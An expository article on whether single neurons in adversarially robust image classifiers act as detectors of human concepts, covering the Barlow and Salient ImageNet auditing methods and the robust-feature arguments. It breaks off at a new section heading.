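# Single neurons as detectors of human concepts in adversarially robust image classifiers

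## Robust image classifiers and the assumption about their neurons

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories. People usually build one by training a convolutional neural network, a stack of layers that each transform the output of the layer below, on a large set of labelled photographs. The standard set is ImageNet, whose most used version has 1,000 categories, or classes, with about 1,300 training photographs for most of them. A network can score well on such a set by relying on the wrong cues. *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2022) gives the example of a network that may recognise cows by the green pasture they usually stand in and then fail on a cow on a beach.

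People who audit classifiers therefore want to know which visual properties a network relies on. From about 2020, some of them adopted a shortcut. They took a network trained to resist small adversarial changes to the image and treated each neuron in its last hidden layer as a detector of one thing a person could name, such as stripes, water or a dog collar. The shortcut depends on an assumption about what those neurons encode, which is usually stated in one line but has several parts.

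### From pixels to a class score

Most of the work discussed here uses ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network that Microsoft researchers introduced in 2015. An image enters it as a grid of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each. A convolutional layer slides many small grids of weights, called filters, across its input. Each filter produces a feature map, a coarse picture whose value at any spot records how strongly the filter's pattern occurs there. Later layers take the maps of earlier layers as their input, so their filters can respond to larger and more complicated patterns, and the maps shrink along the way. The last convolutional block puts out 2,048 maps of only 7 by 7 cells. (*Identification of Star Clusters in M31 from PAndAS Images* (2025), an astronomy paper that uses the network, sets out these sizes layer by layer.)

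Next comes an averaging step. Write $f_j(u,v)$ for the value of map $j$ at cell $(u,v)$. The network averages the 49 cells of each map into one number:

$$\phi_j(x) = \frac{1}{49}\sum_{u,v} f_j(u,v)$$

The 2,048 numbers $\phi_1(x), \dots, \phi_{2048}(x)$ make up the last hidden layer, which many papers call the penultimate or representation layer. Each number is a neuron, which here means one coordinate of a layer's activation vector. The auditing papers call it a "neural feature". Averaging discards position, so a neuron's value reflects how much of a pattern the image contains but not where the pattern is. The 7 by 7 map keeps the location, which an activation heat map shows by laying that map over the image.

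The output head then gives each class $k$ a score, its logit:

$$z_k(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{2048} w_{kj}\,\phi_j(x) + b_k$$

Here $w_{kj}$ is the weight that connects neuron $j$ to class $k$, and $b_k$ is a constant called the bias. The softmax function then turns the 1,000 logits into probabilities, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest logit.

The head is a weighted sum, unlike the long chain of nonlinear steps before it, which nobody can interpret directly. Neuron $j$ adds exactly $w_{kj}\phi_j(x)$ to the score of class $k$, and setting that neuron to zero removes that amount. Since ResNet-50 replaces negative values with zero just before the averaging, $\phi_j(x)$ is never negative, and the sign of the weight alone determines whether the neuron counts for or against a class. The averaging is also a sum, so one can split each contribution further across the 49 cells. *Learning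 Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015) used this to map which regions of an image drive a predicted class, and the heat maps in the auditing papers derive from that technique.

So if someone knew what each $\phi_j$ stood for, they could read the last step of the classification almost as a list of reasons, such as how much the stripes and the grass each counted.

### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

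Networks trained in the ordinary way can misclassify an image after changes too faint for a person to see. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) retells the best-known case, in which a classifier that had recognised a panda labelled it a gibbon after researchers added faint noise to the image. To create this noise, an attacker computes how the network's error would change with each pixel value, then shifts all the values slightly in the direction that increases the error. The altered image is called an adversarial example.

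Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) report in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* that a standard ResNet-50 classifies 76.13% of ImageNet test images correctly, but only 0.13% when an attacker can alter each image within a small limit.

Ordinary training looks for the network weights $\theta$ that make the loss $L_\theta(x,y)$ as small as possible on average over images $x$ with correct labels $y$. (The loss is a number that grows as the network gives the correct class less probability.) Adversarial training puts a second optimisation inside the first:

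$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} L_\theta(x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

For each training image, the inner maximum is the worst loss that any permitted change $\delta$ can cause. The outer minimization adjusts the weights to make this worst-case loss small. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so the trainer approximates it by projected gradient descent. This method starts from a small random change, then repeatedly takes a step that raises the loss and moves the change back inside the budget if it falls outside. Engstrom and colleagues took seven such steps, each of length 0.5, for every batch of images before updating the weights, so this training takes several times as much computation as ordinary training.

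The budget is a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ in the $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the summed squares of all the changes. The robust models in the auditing papers use $\varepsilon = 3$, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. A change of norm 3 spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a ResNet-50 input moves each value by less than 0.008, or about two brightness levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255. A change of the same norm could instead turn three black pixels white. Neither change would alter what a person thinks the picture shows.

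Robustness of this kind lowers accuracy. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 of Engstrom and colleagues correctly classifies 57.90% of unaltered ImageNet images, about 18 points below the standard model, and 35.16% of attacked images. It is therefore only relatively robust, and its training objective covers only small $\ell_2$ changes, not fog or an odd camera angle. Auditors accept the loss of accuracy because Engstrom and colleagues also found the neurons of such a model much easier to interpret.

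### Four claims in one sentence

By 2025 the idea was familiar enough to need no defence. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, introduce it as "a common assumption" that "neurons in robust models encode human-aligned concepts", particularly in layers close to the output. Applied to the auditing tools, that comes to four claims:

1. The model is robust, and this matters to what its neurons encode.
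2. The unit that carries a concept is a single neuron.
3. The layer to look in is the one next to the output head.
4. What the neuron encodes is a human-aligned concept, a visual property that people recognise and can name consistently.

Any of these can fail while the others hold.

Many researchers make the other three claims without the one about robustness. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) proposes a way to label neurons and check the labels, and it works with pretrained networks such as a ResNet-18 for recognising scenes. It concentrates on the last hidden layer because features there are "more likely to align with human-interpretable concepts". Even the sentence in Pahde and colleagues cites three earlier works in support, about feature visualisation, a text model with a sentiment neuron, and the role of individual units in vision networks, none of which studies an adversarially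 trained network. The specific case for robust models comes mainly from Engstrom and colleagues.

Using a single neuron as a concept detector assumes that the concept lies along that neuron rather than along some other direction in the layer. A direction is any weighted combination of a layer's neurons, and a single neuron is the special case with one non-zero weight. A network might encode stripes in its last hidden layer along a direction that mixes forty neurons, in which case it would have no stripes neuron. *Probing the Probes* (2025) uses the usual term, "privileged basis", for the view that concepts are more likely to lie along individual neurons than along arbitrary directions. It also describes the rival hypothesis, superposition, in which a layer encodes more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts have to share neurons. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*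 (2026) assumes that individual coordinates of a network's activations are typically polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated concepts.

Early layers are commonly thought to detect edges and later ones wheels and faces, which would put the most recognisable concepts in the last hidden layer. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) lists a version of this view among the field's misconceptions. It argues that training rewards a network only for correct classification, so we have no good reason to expect the network to learn human concepts by accident. Either way, the last hidden layer has the advantage of being the only hidden layer where a neuron's effect on each class score is a single product, its activation times one weight.

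The last claim requires less than it may seem to, because Freiesleben counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. This definition excludes, for instance, a fine texture statistic that reliably accompanies sweaters but that nobody looks at or has a word for, but it allows concepts that are irrelevant to the class being recognised. Singla and Feizi separate core features, which are always part of the object a class names, from spurious features, which often appear with the object without being part of it, such as flowers in pictures of butterflies. A neuron that fires for flowers supports the assumption as much as one that fires for wings. It is a problem only if a classifier relies on it to recognise butterflies, and auditors want neurons to be readable so that they can find such cases.

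Freiesleben proposes two tests for whether part of a network represents, or "encodes", a concept. The part should become active when the concept is present (coactivation), and removing or altering the part should remove or change the concept's effect on the prediction (functional role). A gallery of images that excite a neuron is evidence of coactivation at most. The logit equation gives the effect of removing one neuron on every score, but a small effect is hard to interpret because several neurons may carry the same concept. Pahde and colleagues list this redundancy among the limits of the single-neuron view. Freiesleben concludes from his survey that networks probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones, and that the evidence for storage in single units is "very weak". Most of that evidence concerns ordinary networks, so it applies less directly to robust ones.

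### A strong and a weak reading

The strong form of the assumption is that each of the 2,048 neurons encodes one human concept. Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020) come close to stating this in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*. They describe a vector in which "each element of the vector encodes some human-interpretable visual attribute", and treat the last hidden layer of a robust ResNet-50 as that vector.

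They named their tool Barlow, after the vision scientist Horace Barlow, who in 1972 proposed a similar doctrine for the brain. He argued that perception corresponds to the activity of a few high-level nerve cells, each standing for a pattern "of the order of complexity of the events symbolized by a word" (quoted in Information Philosopher's *Horace Barlow*). According to *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, neuroscientists have since found many cells that do not fit the idea of one cell with one job, especially in the association and motor areas of the cortex.

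The weak reading is that the neurons that matter most to a class are usable as concept detectors. This is closer to what the audits need and to the premise of Singla and Feizi's own later method, which is that neurons in this layer "often correspond to human-interpretable visual attributes". They don't say how often, and a few pages later they drop the word. But their procedure relies only on the weak reading. For each class, they average every neuron's activation over the images that the robust model assigns to the class, multiply by the neuron's weight for that class, and keep the five neurons with the largest products. They did this for 232 classes, giving 1,160 class-neuron pairs. Because the same neuron can appear under several classes, the study covers at most 57% of the layer, and the neurons it covers are far from a random sample. The strong reading would therefore remain open even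 if every one of them were a perfectly clean detector.

The weak reading also allows a neuron to respond to different things in different classes. Singla and Feizi show their human judges only images that the model has assigned to the class in question, so a neuron that responds to water in pictures of ducks and to something quite different in pictures of kitchens would pass as a water detector for the duck class. Such a neuron is polysemantic and a counterexample to the strong reading, but it may not be a problem for an auditor who wants to know whether a model relies on water to recognise ducks.

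Researchers still give these neurons names. *LINE* (2026), a method that uses a language model to propose labels, compares its labels for neurons from *Salient ImageNet* with those of DEXTER, a labelling method from 2025. For neuron 1515, LINE gives "pickup" and DEXTER "truck"; for neuron 1067, "golfcart" and "tractor"; for neuron 121, "head" and "child". An auditor could accept the first disagreement. The last matters more, because a head is part of a person or an animal, while a child in the picture may be unrelated to the class.

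## How the assumption is used to find and label concepts

An auditor who accepts at least the weak reading still has to choose which of the 2,048 neurons to inspect and work out what each one responds to. Barlow picks the neurons that best predict a classifier's mistakes, while *Salient ImageNet* picks those that add most to a class's score. Both take their neurons from a robust ResNet-50, even when they audit an ordinary classifier.

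### Barlow: reading concepts off a decision tree

Suppose an ordinary ResNet-50 misses many of the purses in ImageNet, and an engineer wants to know what the missed purses have in common. The procedure that Singla and colleagues designed for this takes its inspiration from fault tree analysis, a technique in safety engineering for tracing a failure back to its causes. It runs as follows:

1. Pass every purse image through the robust network and record the 2,048 activations of its last hidden layer.
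2. Pass the same images through the audited network and mark each prediction right or wrong.
3. Compute the mutual information between each neuron and the right-or-wrong mark, which measures how much knowing the neuron's activation reduces one's uncertainty about the mark. Keep the 20 neurons with the highest values.
4. Train a decision tree, at most three levels deep, to predict the mark from those 20 neurons. Each split in the tree compares one neuron with a threshold.
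5. Find the leaves of the tree where errors concentrate, and look at what the neurons on the way to them respond to.

"Every purse image" can mean the images that ImageNet labels as purses, in which case the tree describes purses the network misses. It can also mean the images that the audited network classifies as purses, in which case the tree describes false positives.

Singla and colleagues counted a leaf as a useful description if its error rate was more than 10 percentage points above that of the whole class and it held over a fifth of the class's errors. For each of the 1,000 classes, they tested the leaf with the largest product of error rate and share of errors. With images grouped by label, that leaf met both criteria for 59.6% of classes when the tree had a single split and for 90.0% when it had three levels. With images grouped by prediction, the figures were 21.1% and 64.9%.

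The audited network misclassified 30.85% of the images labelled as purses. The best single split was on neuron 1456 of the robust network. The leaf where this neuron's activation was below 0.3641 had an error rate of 41.79% and contained 64% of all errors on purses. These figures imply that the leaf holds a little under half of the purses and that the error rate among the rest is about 21%. The images that activate neuron 1456 most show purses with a buckle, and a random sample of the errors in the leaf shows purses without one. Among images that the network classified as Rhodesian Ridgebacks, a breed of dog, the error rate was 20.93%. It rose to 31.84% where neuron 1634, apparently a detector of dog collars, was below its threshold.

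Singla and colleagues call the buckle on a purse an overemphasised feature, because it is part of the purse but the classifier relies on it too much. They suggest masking buckles in some of the training images. For the collar on a Ridgeback, which is not part of the dog, they suggest adding more photographs of Ridgebacks without collars.

The first four steps work even if the neurons don't correspond to human concepts. The classifier gets purse images wrong more often when neuron 1456 has a low value, and this would still be true if the neuron responded to nothing a person could name. The assumption is needed to interpret that low value as "no buckle". The tree's design also depends on the assumption, because each split uses a single neuron. If the network represented buckles as a direction combining forty neurons, it would be hard to separate images with and without buckles using a three-level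 tree.

The neurons also belong to a different network from the one being audited. Singla and colleagues accept this and suggest treating the robust neurons as "attributes of the data" in such cases. Barlow can therefore show that an ordinary network fails more often on purses without buckles, but not that the network has a buckle detector or even that it uses buckles. The failures might have another cause, such as odd camera angles that are more common in photos without a visible buckle. Singla and colleagues describe their findings as correlations and list causal tests as future work.

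### Heat maps and feature attacks

To judge what a neuron responds to, a person first looks at the images, usually five or six, that activate it most. These images often have several things in common. Singla and colleagues show a set of landscapes in which the neuron might be responding to the sky, the water or the ground.

An auditor can settle such cases with an activation heat map. The auditor takes the neuron's 7 by 7 feature map from just before the averaging step, rescales its values to run from 0 to 1, enlarges it to the size of the image and overlays it in colour. In the landscapes, the red areas fall on the ground. The method takes little compute but is coarse, since each cell of the map corresponds to a patch of 32 by 32 pixels. Because each map is rescaled separately, red marks where the neuron responds most within that image, even if the response is weak.

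Sometimes the red area covers two things at once. Singla and Feizi show images in which it takes in both a cougar and some wires. For these cases the auditor turns to a feature attack, which changes the image so as to raise the neuron's activation:

$$x' = \arg\max_{\|x'-x\|_2 \le \rho} \phi_j(x')$$

The auditor computes how $\phi_j$ would change with each pixel value, moves all the pixels a step in the direction that raises $\phi_j$, and repeats. Barlow takes 500 steps of size 1, and *Salient ImageNet* takes 25 steps of size 40. Both set the limit $\rho$ at 500, compared with 3 in adversarial training. If 500 and 3 are on the same pixel scale, the limit of 500 has no effect, because an all-black and an all-white image are about 388 apart. In the cougar images, this attack strengthens the wires, so Singla and Feizi conclude that the neuron responds to wires.

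Heat maps can be made for any convolutional network, but feature attacks depend on robust training. Singla and colleagues found that feature attacks on an ordinary network produce noisy images with changes that people cannot see. In practice, people rely more on the heat maps. When Singla and Feizi asked crowd workers to explain their judgements, the workers wrote "highlighted", the study's word for the heat maps, more than 1,200 times and "amplified", its word for the feature attacks, 29 times. This is partly because the instructions told workers to use the attacks only where the heat maps were unclear.

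### Salient ImageNet: choosing neurons by importance

Barlow misses concepts that a network relies on without making errors, a limitation Singla and Feizi set out to remove. If a network recognises every plate correctly because there is food on it, for example, there are no errors for the food neuron to predict. The neuron's mutual information with the errors is then close to zero, so Barlow never selects it.

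Singla and Feizi therefore ignore errors and rank neurons by the product of average activation and weight. With $\bar\phi_j^{(k)}$ for the average activation of neuron $j$ on the images that the robust model assigns to class $k$, the neuron's importance for the class is:

$$I_{kj} = w_{kj}\,\bar\phi_j^{(k)}$$

A neuron's importance is its contribution to the average logit of class $k$ on those images. Since the logit is a weighted sum, the importances of all 2,048 neurons, plus the bias, add up to that average.

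Here is an example with invented numbers, for the class "drake" (a male duck) and six neurons whose concepts we pretend to know:

| Neuron | Average activation | Weight for "drake" | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| water | 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| green head | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| feathers | 1.2 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| ice | 0.1 | 1.20 | 0.12 |
| grass | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| fur | 0.2 | −0.50 | −0.10 |

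An auditor who kept only the top three neurons would inspect those for water, green head and feathers. The ice neuron has the largest weight but ranks fourth because few of the drakes are on ice. If it has an activation of 2.0 in one image out of twenty and zero in the rest, it adds 2.4 to the score when it fires, which is more than any other neuron adds on average. The importance score can therefore miss a cue that is decisive in only a few images.

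It also treats each class separately. If the water neuron added 0.60 to the score of every class, it would still rank first for drakes, even though it would not affect the prediction, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores.

Singla and Feizi kept the top five neurons per class. They drew most of their 232 classes from those on which an ordinary or a robust ResNet-50 was most or least accurate, so the set is not a random sample of ImageNet.

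### Five workers and a vote

For each class-neuron pair, Singla and Feizi showed crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk two panels. One described the class with a definition, links to Wikipedia and three example images. The other showed the five images that most activated the neuron, out of those the robust model assigned to the class, along with their heat maps and feature attacks. The workers said whether the highlighted attribute was part of the main object, part of a separate object, or background. They also gave a reason and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

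Five workers judged each pair. The neuron counted as core for that class if most of them chose the main object, and as spurious if most chose either of the other answers.

Singla and Feizi changed how they distinguished core from spurious attributes. They first told workers that a spurious attribute is one that could be missing without changing the object's label. Workers then marked limbs as spurious for dogs, since a dog is recognisable without them. The final instructions asked only whether the attribute is part of the object. Singla and Feizi also give a more formal definition, in which the spurious features are independent of the label once the core features are known. For example, someone who has already seen the whole duck learns nothing more from the water around it about whether it is a duck. Singla and Feizi call this definition incomplete because it leaves out other confounding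 factors.

The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 pairs to be spurious and 1,000 to be core. They found at least one spurious neuron for 93 of the 232 classes, and for three classes (space bar, miniskirt and seatbelt) all five neurons were spurious. Spurious neurons were more common at ranks four and five than in the top three, which suggests that there are others below the top five.

These counts depend on the assumption. The workers' question is worded as if the neuron has one visual attribute, and all three possible answers are about where that attribute belongs. A worker who saw no common concept in the five images could report low confidence, but the neuron would still be labeled core or spurious by vote, and a close vote counts as much as a unanimous one. So the 1,160 labels are not evidence that 1,160 neurons each detect one thing.

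### Testing other networks with noise

The labels make it possible to test networks that have nothing to do with the robust one. For each pair, Singla and Feizi took the 65 images of the class that activated the neuron most, about 5% of the class's training images, and kept each heat map as a mask $m$ with values between 0 and 1. (In a follow-up check, workers agreed for 95% of the spurious pairs that the maps still marked the same attribute.) They then added random noise $z$ where the mask is high:

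$$x_{\text{noisy}} = x + \sigma\,(z \odot m)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. At the value used, 0.25, a person can still recognise everything in the picture. Noise is used instead of blacking out the region because black patches never appear in the networks' training data, so a drop in accuracy might only mean that the patch is unfamiliar.

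An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 95.4% of drake images correctly. Adding noise to the regions marked by the two spurious neurons, one of which marks water, lowered its accuracy by 41.5 and 46.1 points. Adding noise to the regions marked by the three core neurons, such as the bird's head, lowered it by 0 to 4.6 points. With 65 images per neuron, a drop of 41.5 points means 27 fewer images classified correctly, which is a large effect on a small sample. Noise on fingers lowered accuracy on band-aids by a similar amount. In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious neuron, noise on a spurious neuron's region lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise on the region of at least one core neuron.

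Water usually fills more of the picture than a duck's head does, so the spurious regions receive more noise, but Singla and Feizi found similar trends when they repeated the comparison with the total amount of noise roughly equal. A harder problem is that the masks can overlap, so if the water neuron's map covers part of the duck, some of the "spurious" noise damages the duck.

### All of ImageNet, and training on the masks

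Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, applied the same procedure to the remaining 768 classes, bringing the total to 5,000 pairs. Workers judged 4,370 of these core and 630 spurious. The spurious pairs covered 357 classes, and for 15 classes all five neurons were spurious. The University of Maryland's *Salient Imagenet Dataset* site offers 6,405,835 masks, five for each of ImageNet's 1,281,167 training images.

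Covering every class showed how often classes share neurons. One neuron, which seems to respond to mountains, is spurious for Alpine ibex (a wild goat), ski and marmot, but core for mountain, valley and volcano. A neuron is therefore spurious only in relation to a particular class, so an auditor could not delete a network's spurious neurons without harming other classes.

Singla, Moayeri and Feizi also criticized the earlier noise test because its core and spurious scores came from different sets of images, some masks overlapped, and the spurious masks were less reliable than the core ones. They instead merged each image's core masks into one, enlarged it to cover more of the object, and treated everything outside it as spurious. The new test depends less on the neurons labelled spurious, but more on the core neurons together covering the whole object.

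Their larger aim was to use the masks in training. Ordinary training rewards a network for correct answers however it reaches them. Core Risk Minimization adds noise to everything outside the core mask $c$ and asks the network to classify the image correctly all the same:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,c,y)}\;\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[L_\theta\big(x + z\odot(1-c),\,y\big)\right]$$

Here $z$ is noise of strength $\sigma$. The image is unchanged where the mask is 1, so a mask that covers the whole image makes the objective the same as ordinary training. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi wanted this property because spurious features are sometimes useful. For example, a flame is not part of a matchstick, but it is the best evidence of one when it is so bright that it hides the stick.

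In practice they drew one sample of noise per image and left the noise out of randomly chosen batches, because networks always trained with it did worse on clean images. They also penalized the network's sensitivity to pixels outside the mask. Averaged over four runs, the combination raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 52.0% to 63.9% with noise outside the core region and from 74.4% to 75.0% on clean images. With noise on the core region instead, accuracy fell from 12.1% to 9.0%, which is desirable because the network should depend on the object.

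The gain is hard to interpret, though, because the test resembles the training. A network trained to ignore noise in backgrounds should do well on a test that adds noise there, but it may still rely on water when the water has no added noise. Singla, Moayeri and Feizi correct for general noise tolerance by dividing the gap between the two accuracies by the largest gap possible at the same average accuracy. This measure also rose, from 0.62 to 0.76, but it does not correct for having learned to ignore noise in one particular part of the image.

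### Ranking images by spuriosity

*Spuriosity Rankings* (2022), a later paper from the same line of work, does without the noise and compares natural photographs instead. Let $S(k)$ be the set of neurons that workers labelled spurious for class $k$, and let $\mu_{jk}$ and $\sigma_{jk}$ be the mean and standard deviation of neuron $j$ over the images of that class. The spuriosity of an image is the average of its standardised activations:

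$$s(x) = \frac{1}{|S(k)|}\sum_{j\in S(k)}\frac{\phi_j(x)-\mu_{jk}}{\sigma_{jk}}$$

If an image of a drake activates the water neuron at 2.1, and the class has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4 for that neuron, the activation is 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. If a second spurious neuron, for reeds, is half a standard deviation below its mean, the image's spuriosity is the average of the two, (1.5 − 0.5)/2 = 0.5. Without the standardisation, a neuron with large activations would dominate the ranking.

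Sorting a class's images by this spuriosity score puts ducks on open water at the top and ducks in car parks at the bottom. An auditor can then compare any classifier's accuracy at the two ends. The paper calls the difference the spurious gap and measures it for 89 ImageNet models. It also uses the ranking to repair classifiers by tuning them on low-spuriosity images.

For workers to label a neuron, only its most activating images need to share a concept. Ranking images by the neuron also requires its activation to follow the strength of the cue across its whole range, so that a low value means little or no water. The checks behind the 5,000 labels drew only on the 260 most activating images of each class, about a fifth of the class, whereas half of the images in a spurious gap come from the bottom of the ranking.

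Singla and Feizi had recommended training a new robust model for every new dataset, which takes a lot of computation. *Spuriosity Rankings* reduces this by keeping the ImageNet-trained robust network fixed and training only a new linear head on its last hidden layer. For a two-class problem, the head has 4,098 parameters (2,048 weights and a bias for each class). The importance scoring and labelling then work as before. The paper applies this method to Waterbirds, a benchmark of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, and to two face datasets, CelebA and UTKFace.

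The variant also relies on the assumption that neurons trained on ImageNet already include a detector for whatever cue matters in the new data. This is likely for Waterbirds, because ImageNet has many images of water and forest. Faces are a harder case. Researchers usually use CelebA to study hair-colour classifiers that rely on gender, and Singla and Feizi name gender and race as signals their method might miss, because heat maps and feature attacks may not make them visible.

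### What labelling neurons saved

Before these methods, an auditor who suspected spurious features had to list candidates, pay people to label them across the dataset, and sometimes collect new photographs, such as cows on beaches. This was expensive and could find only features that someone had already thought of. With a robust network, the candidates come from the neurons, so an auditor can find unsuspected ones, such as fingers in photographs of band-aids.

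This saved considerable labour, because workers looked at only five images per pair and the heat maps then marked the same attribute on 65. Singla and Feizi paid ten cents a task, so five answers on each of 1,160 pairs would cost about $580.

*Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021) presents a related method, which fits a new output head with few non-zero weights so that each class depends on a handful of neurons that a person can inspect. The paper's conclusion describes the method as applicable to any deep network with a final linear layer. Singla and Feizi object that the method cannot explain the failures of ordinary networks, and that the workers in the study had to find what several images had in common without a heat map.

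Taking candidates from neurons limits the list to features that the robust network learned and that reached the top five. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) point out in *SpurLens* that the procedure found no spurious cues for nearly two-thirds of ImageNet classes. Some of those classes probably have spurious cues that the procedure missed.

### Uses in 2025 and 2026

More recent audits have kept parts of the approach but mostly dropped the labelled neurons of a robust network. Hosseini and colleagues keep the ranking and the spurious gap, and apply them to models that answer questions about images. For each object, GPT-4 lists 32 cues, which are things that often appear near it. An object detector then scores every image for each cue, and the cue with the largest gap is selected. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, GPT-4o-mini recognised objects 88.0% of the time with the strongest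 cue present and 67.6% without it.

This method again relies on a list of concepts written in advance, now by a language model. The cues already have names, so crowd workers don't have to interpret heat maps. But the method filters out cues that are hard for the detector to recognize, such as sunlight, and it misses any cue that neither GPT-4 nor a person would think of. The main appeal of starting from neurons was that it could reveal cues nobody would think of.

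*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) instead uses single neurons from a model without robust training. For each of 26 ImageNet classes, it takes the neurons most relevant to the class in the last feature layer of a ResNet50v2, a more recently trained ResNet-50, and scores how closely each neuron aligns with concepts that are valid or spurious for that class. For the class "ox", it adds a check that needs no masks, comparing the ox scores of generated pictures of the spurious concepts with those of real test images. The two sets of scores were harder to tell apart when the generated pictures combined several of the concepts.

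In medical imaging, Pahde and colleagues use single neurons to find images with artefacts, such as a ruler next to a skin lesion or a pacemaker in a chest X-ray. Like Singla and Feizi, they rank images by a neuron's activation, so that annotators can start with the most likely ones. However, their networks start from ordinary ImageNet weights, and they use labelled images to choose the best neuron for each artefact. The neuron therefore helps to find more cases of a known problem, which a person or another method has to discover first. Pahde and colleagues also test combinations of neurons for this task, as *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, 2023) did with a robust classifier.

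Singla and Feizi's distinction between core and non-core features has spread to work that doesn't use their method. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) applies it to vision transformers, which process images as patches, and detects the features in a different way.

The labelled neurons are now used mostly as test material, as they are for LINE. Moayeri, Singla and Feizi used robust neurons to rank the images of Hard ImageNet (2022), a set of 15 classes with very strong spurious cues. Hosseini and colleagues still test on this dataset.

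## Why adversarial training is expected to produce recognisable features

The auditing methods use neurons from robust networks because of an argument about what people overlook. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues stated the argument briefly in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), and a year later Engstrom and colleagues based their study of the last hidden layer on it.

People do not notice very small changes in pixel values. A network that classifies well under every such change cannot rely on patterns that a small change would erase or reverse, however well those patterns predict the class. People mostly do not see such patterns, so the features the network uses instead are more likely to be ones a person would recognise.

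Engstrom and colleagues compare adversarial training with the design of convolutional layers, which build in insensitivity to an object's position in the picture. In both cases, a designer picks a change that people ignore and makes the network insensitive to it too.

The claim that people ignore the permitted changes is true almost by definition, because researchers choose the changes for that reason. The rest of the argument needs evidence that ordinary networks use patterns people cannot see, that the neurons become insensitive to the changes as well as the predicted class, and that people can recognise the patterns that remain.

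### Predictive patterns that people cannot see

Tsipras and colleagues use a toy problem to show how a classifier learns to depend on fragile patterns. The label $y$ is +1 or −1. One measurement, $x_1$, equals the label 95% of the time. Each of the $d$ other measurements is nearly pure noise, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of $\eta y$, where $\eta$ is small.

Suppose $d$ is 900 and $\eta$ is 0.1. Any one of the noisy measurements is almost useless, but their average has a mean of $0.1y$ and a standard deviation of 1/30, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained for accuracy will use the average. An attacker who may shift every measurement by 0.2 can move the mean of this average from $0.1y$ to $-0.1y$, which makes its sign wrong 99.9% of the time. The same shift cannot change the sign of $x_1$. Adversarial training therefore leads the classifier to ignore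 the average and rely on $x_1$, which gives 95% accuracy.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that every classifier faces this trade-off in their problem. One with 99% accuracy on unaltered inputs gets at most 19% right under attack. The trade-off may partly explain why robust ImageNet models lose accuracy on unaltered photographs. But the toy problem does not model human perception. The measurement $x_1$ withstands the attack because it is large, and a person would not necessarily recognise a large signal.

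Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, turned the idea into definitions. For a problem with two classes, a feature is any function $f$ that assigns a number to an image, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if it still does so after the worst permitted change:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[y\,f(x)\right] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma > 0$$

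A non-robust feature is correlated with the correct label, but the correlation does not survive adversarial changes to the image. Ilyas and colleagues treat the activations of a deep network's last hidden layer as the features that the classifier uses, so their features are the same units that the auditing papers call neurons.

In their best-known experiment, they trained a network on images whose labels look wrong to people. For each training image, they picked a target class at random and altered the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class. They then labelled the altered image with the target class, so a picture that still looked like a dog might be labelled "ship". A new network trained only on these images correctly classified 63.3% of the normal, correctly labelled test images of CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. Guessing would give 10%, and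 a network trained on the original data reached 95.3%. On Restricted ImageNet, which merges 203 ImageNet classes into nine broad ones such as dog, bird and insect, the new network reached 87.9% and the one trained on the original data reached 96.6%.

The random labels might still correlate slightly with the visible content of the images, so Ilyas and colleagues also ran a harder version in which a fixed rule chose the target. Every dog might be labelled "cat", for example. A network that learned from the visible content would then learn the wrong labels and fail on the normal test. The networks still scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on Restricted ImageNet. Image datasets must therefore contain patterns that people do not see but that are informative enough for classification.

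In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues took an unrelated image for each training image and altered it to produce nearly the same activations as the training image in the last hidden layer of a robust network. A new network trained on the altered images was accurate and also fairly robust, even without adversarial training. When they matched the activations of a standard network instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness. The last hidden layer of the robust network seems to encode few of the delicate patterns.

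Later work disputes how much of adversarial vulnerability this explains. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that exploit non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular network's weights. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for such cases. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are generally useful, because if they were, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone. The shared-invariance argument can hold even if both objections are right, because it requires only that ordinary classifiers use some non-robust features. But to the extent that adversarial training only repairs blind spots, there is less reason to expect it to produce more recognisable neurons.

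### Gradients that follow edges

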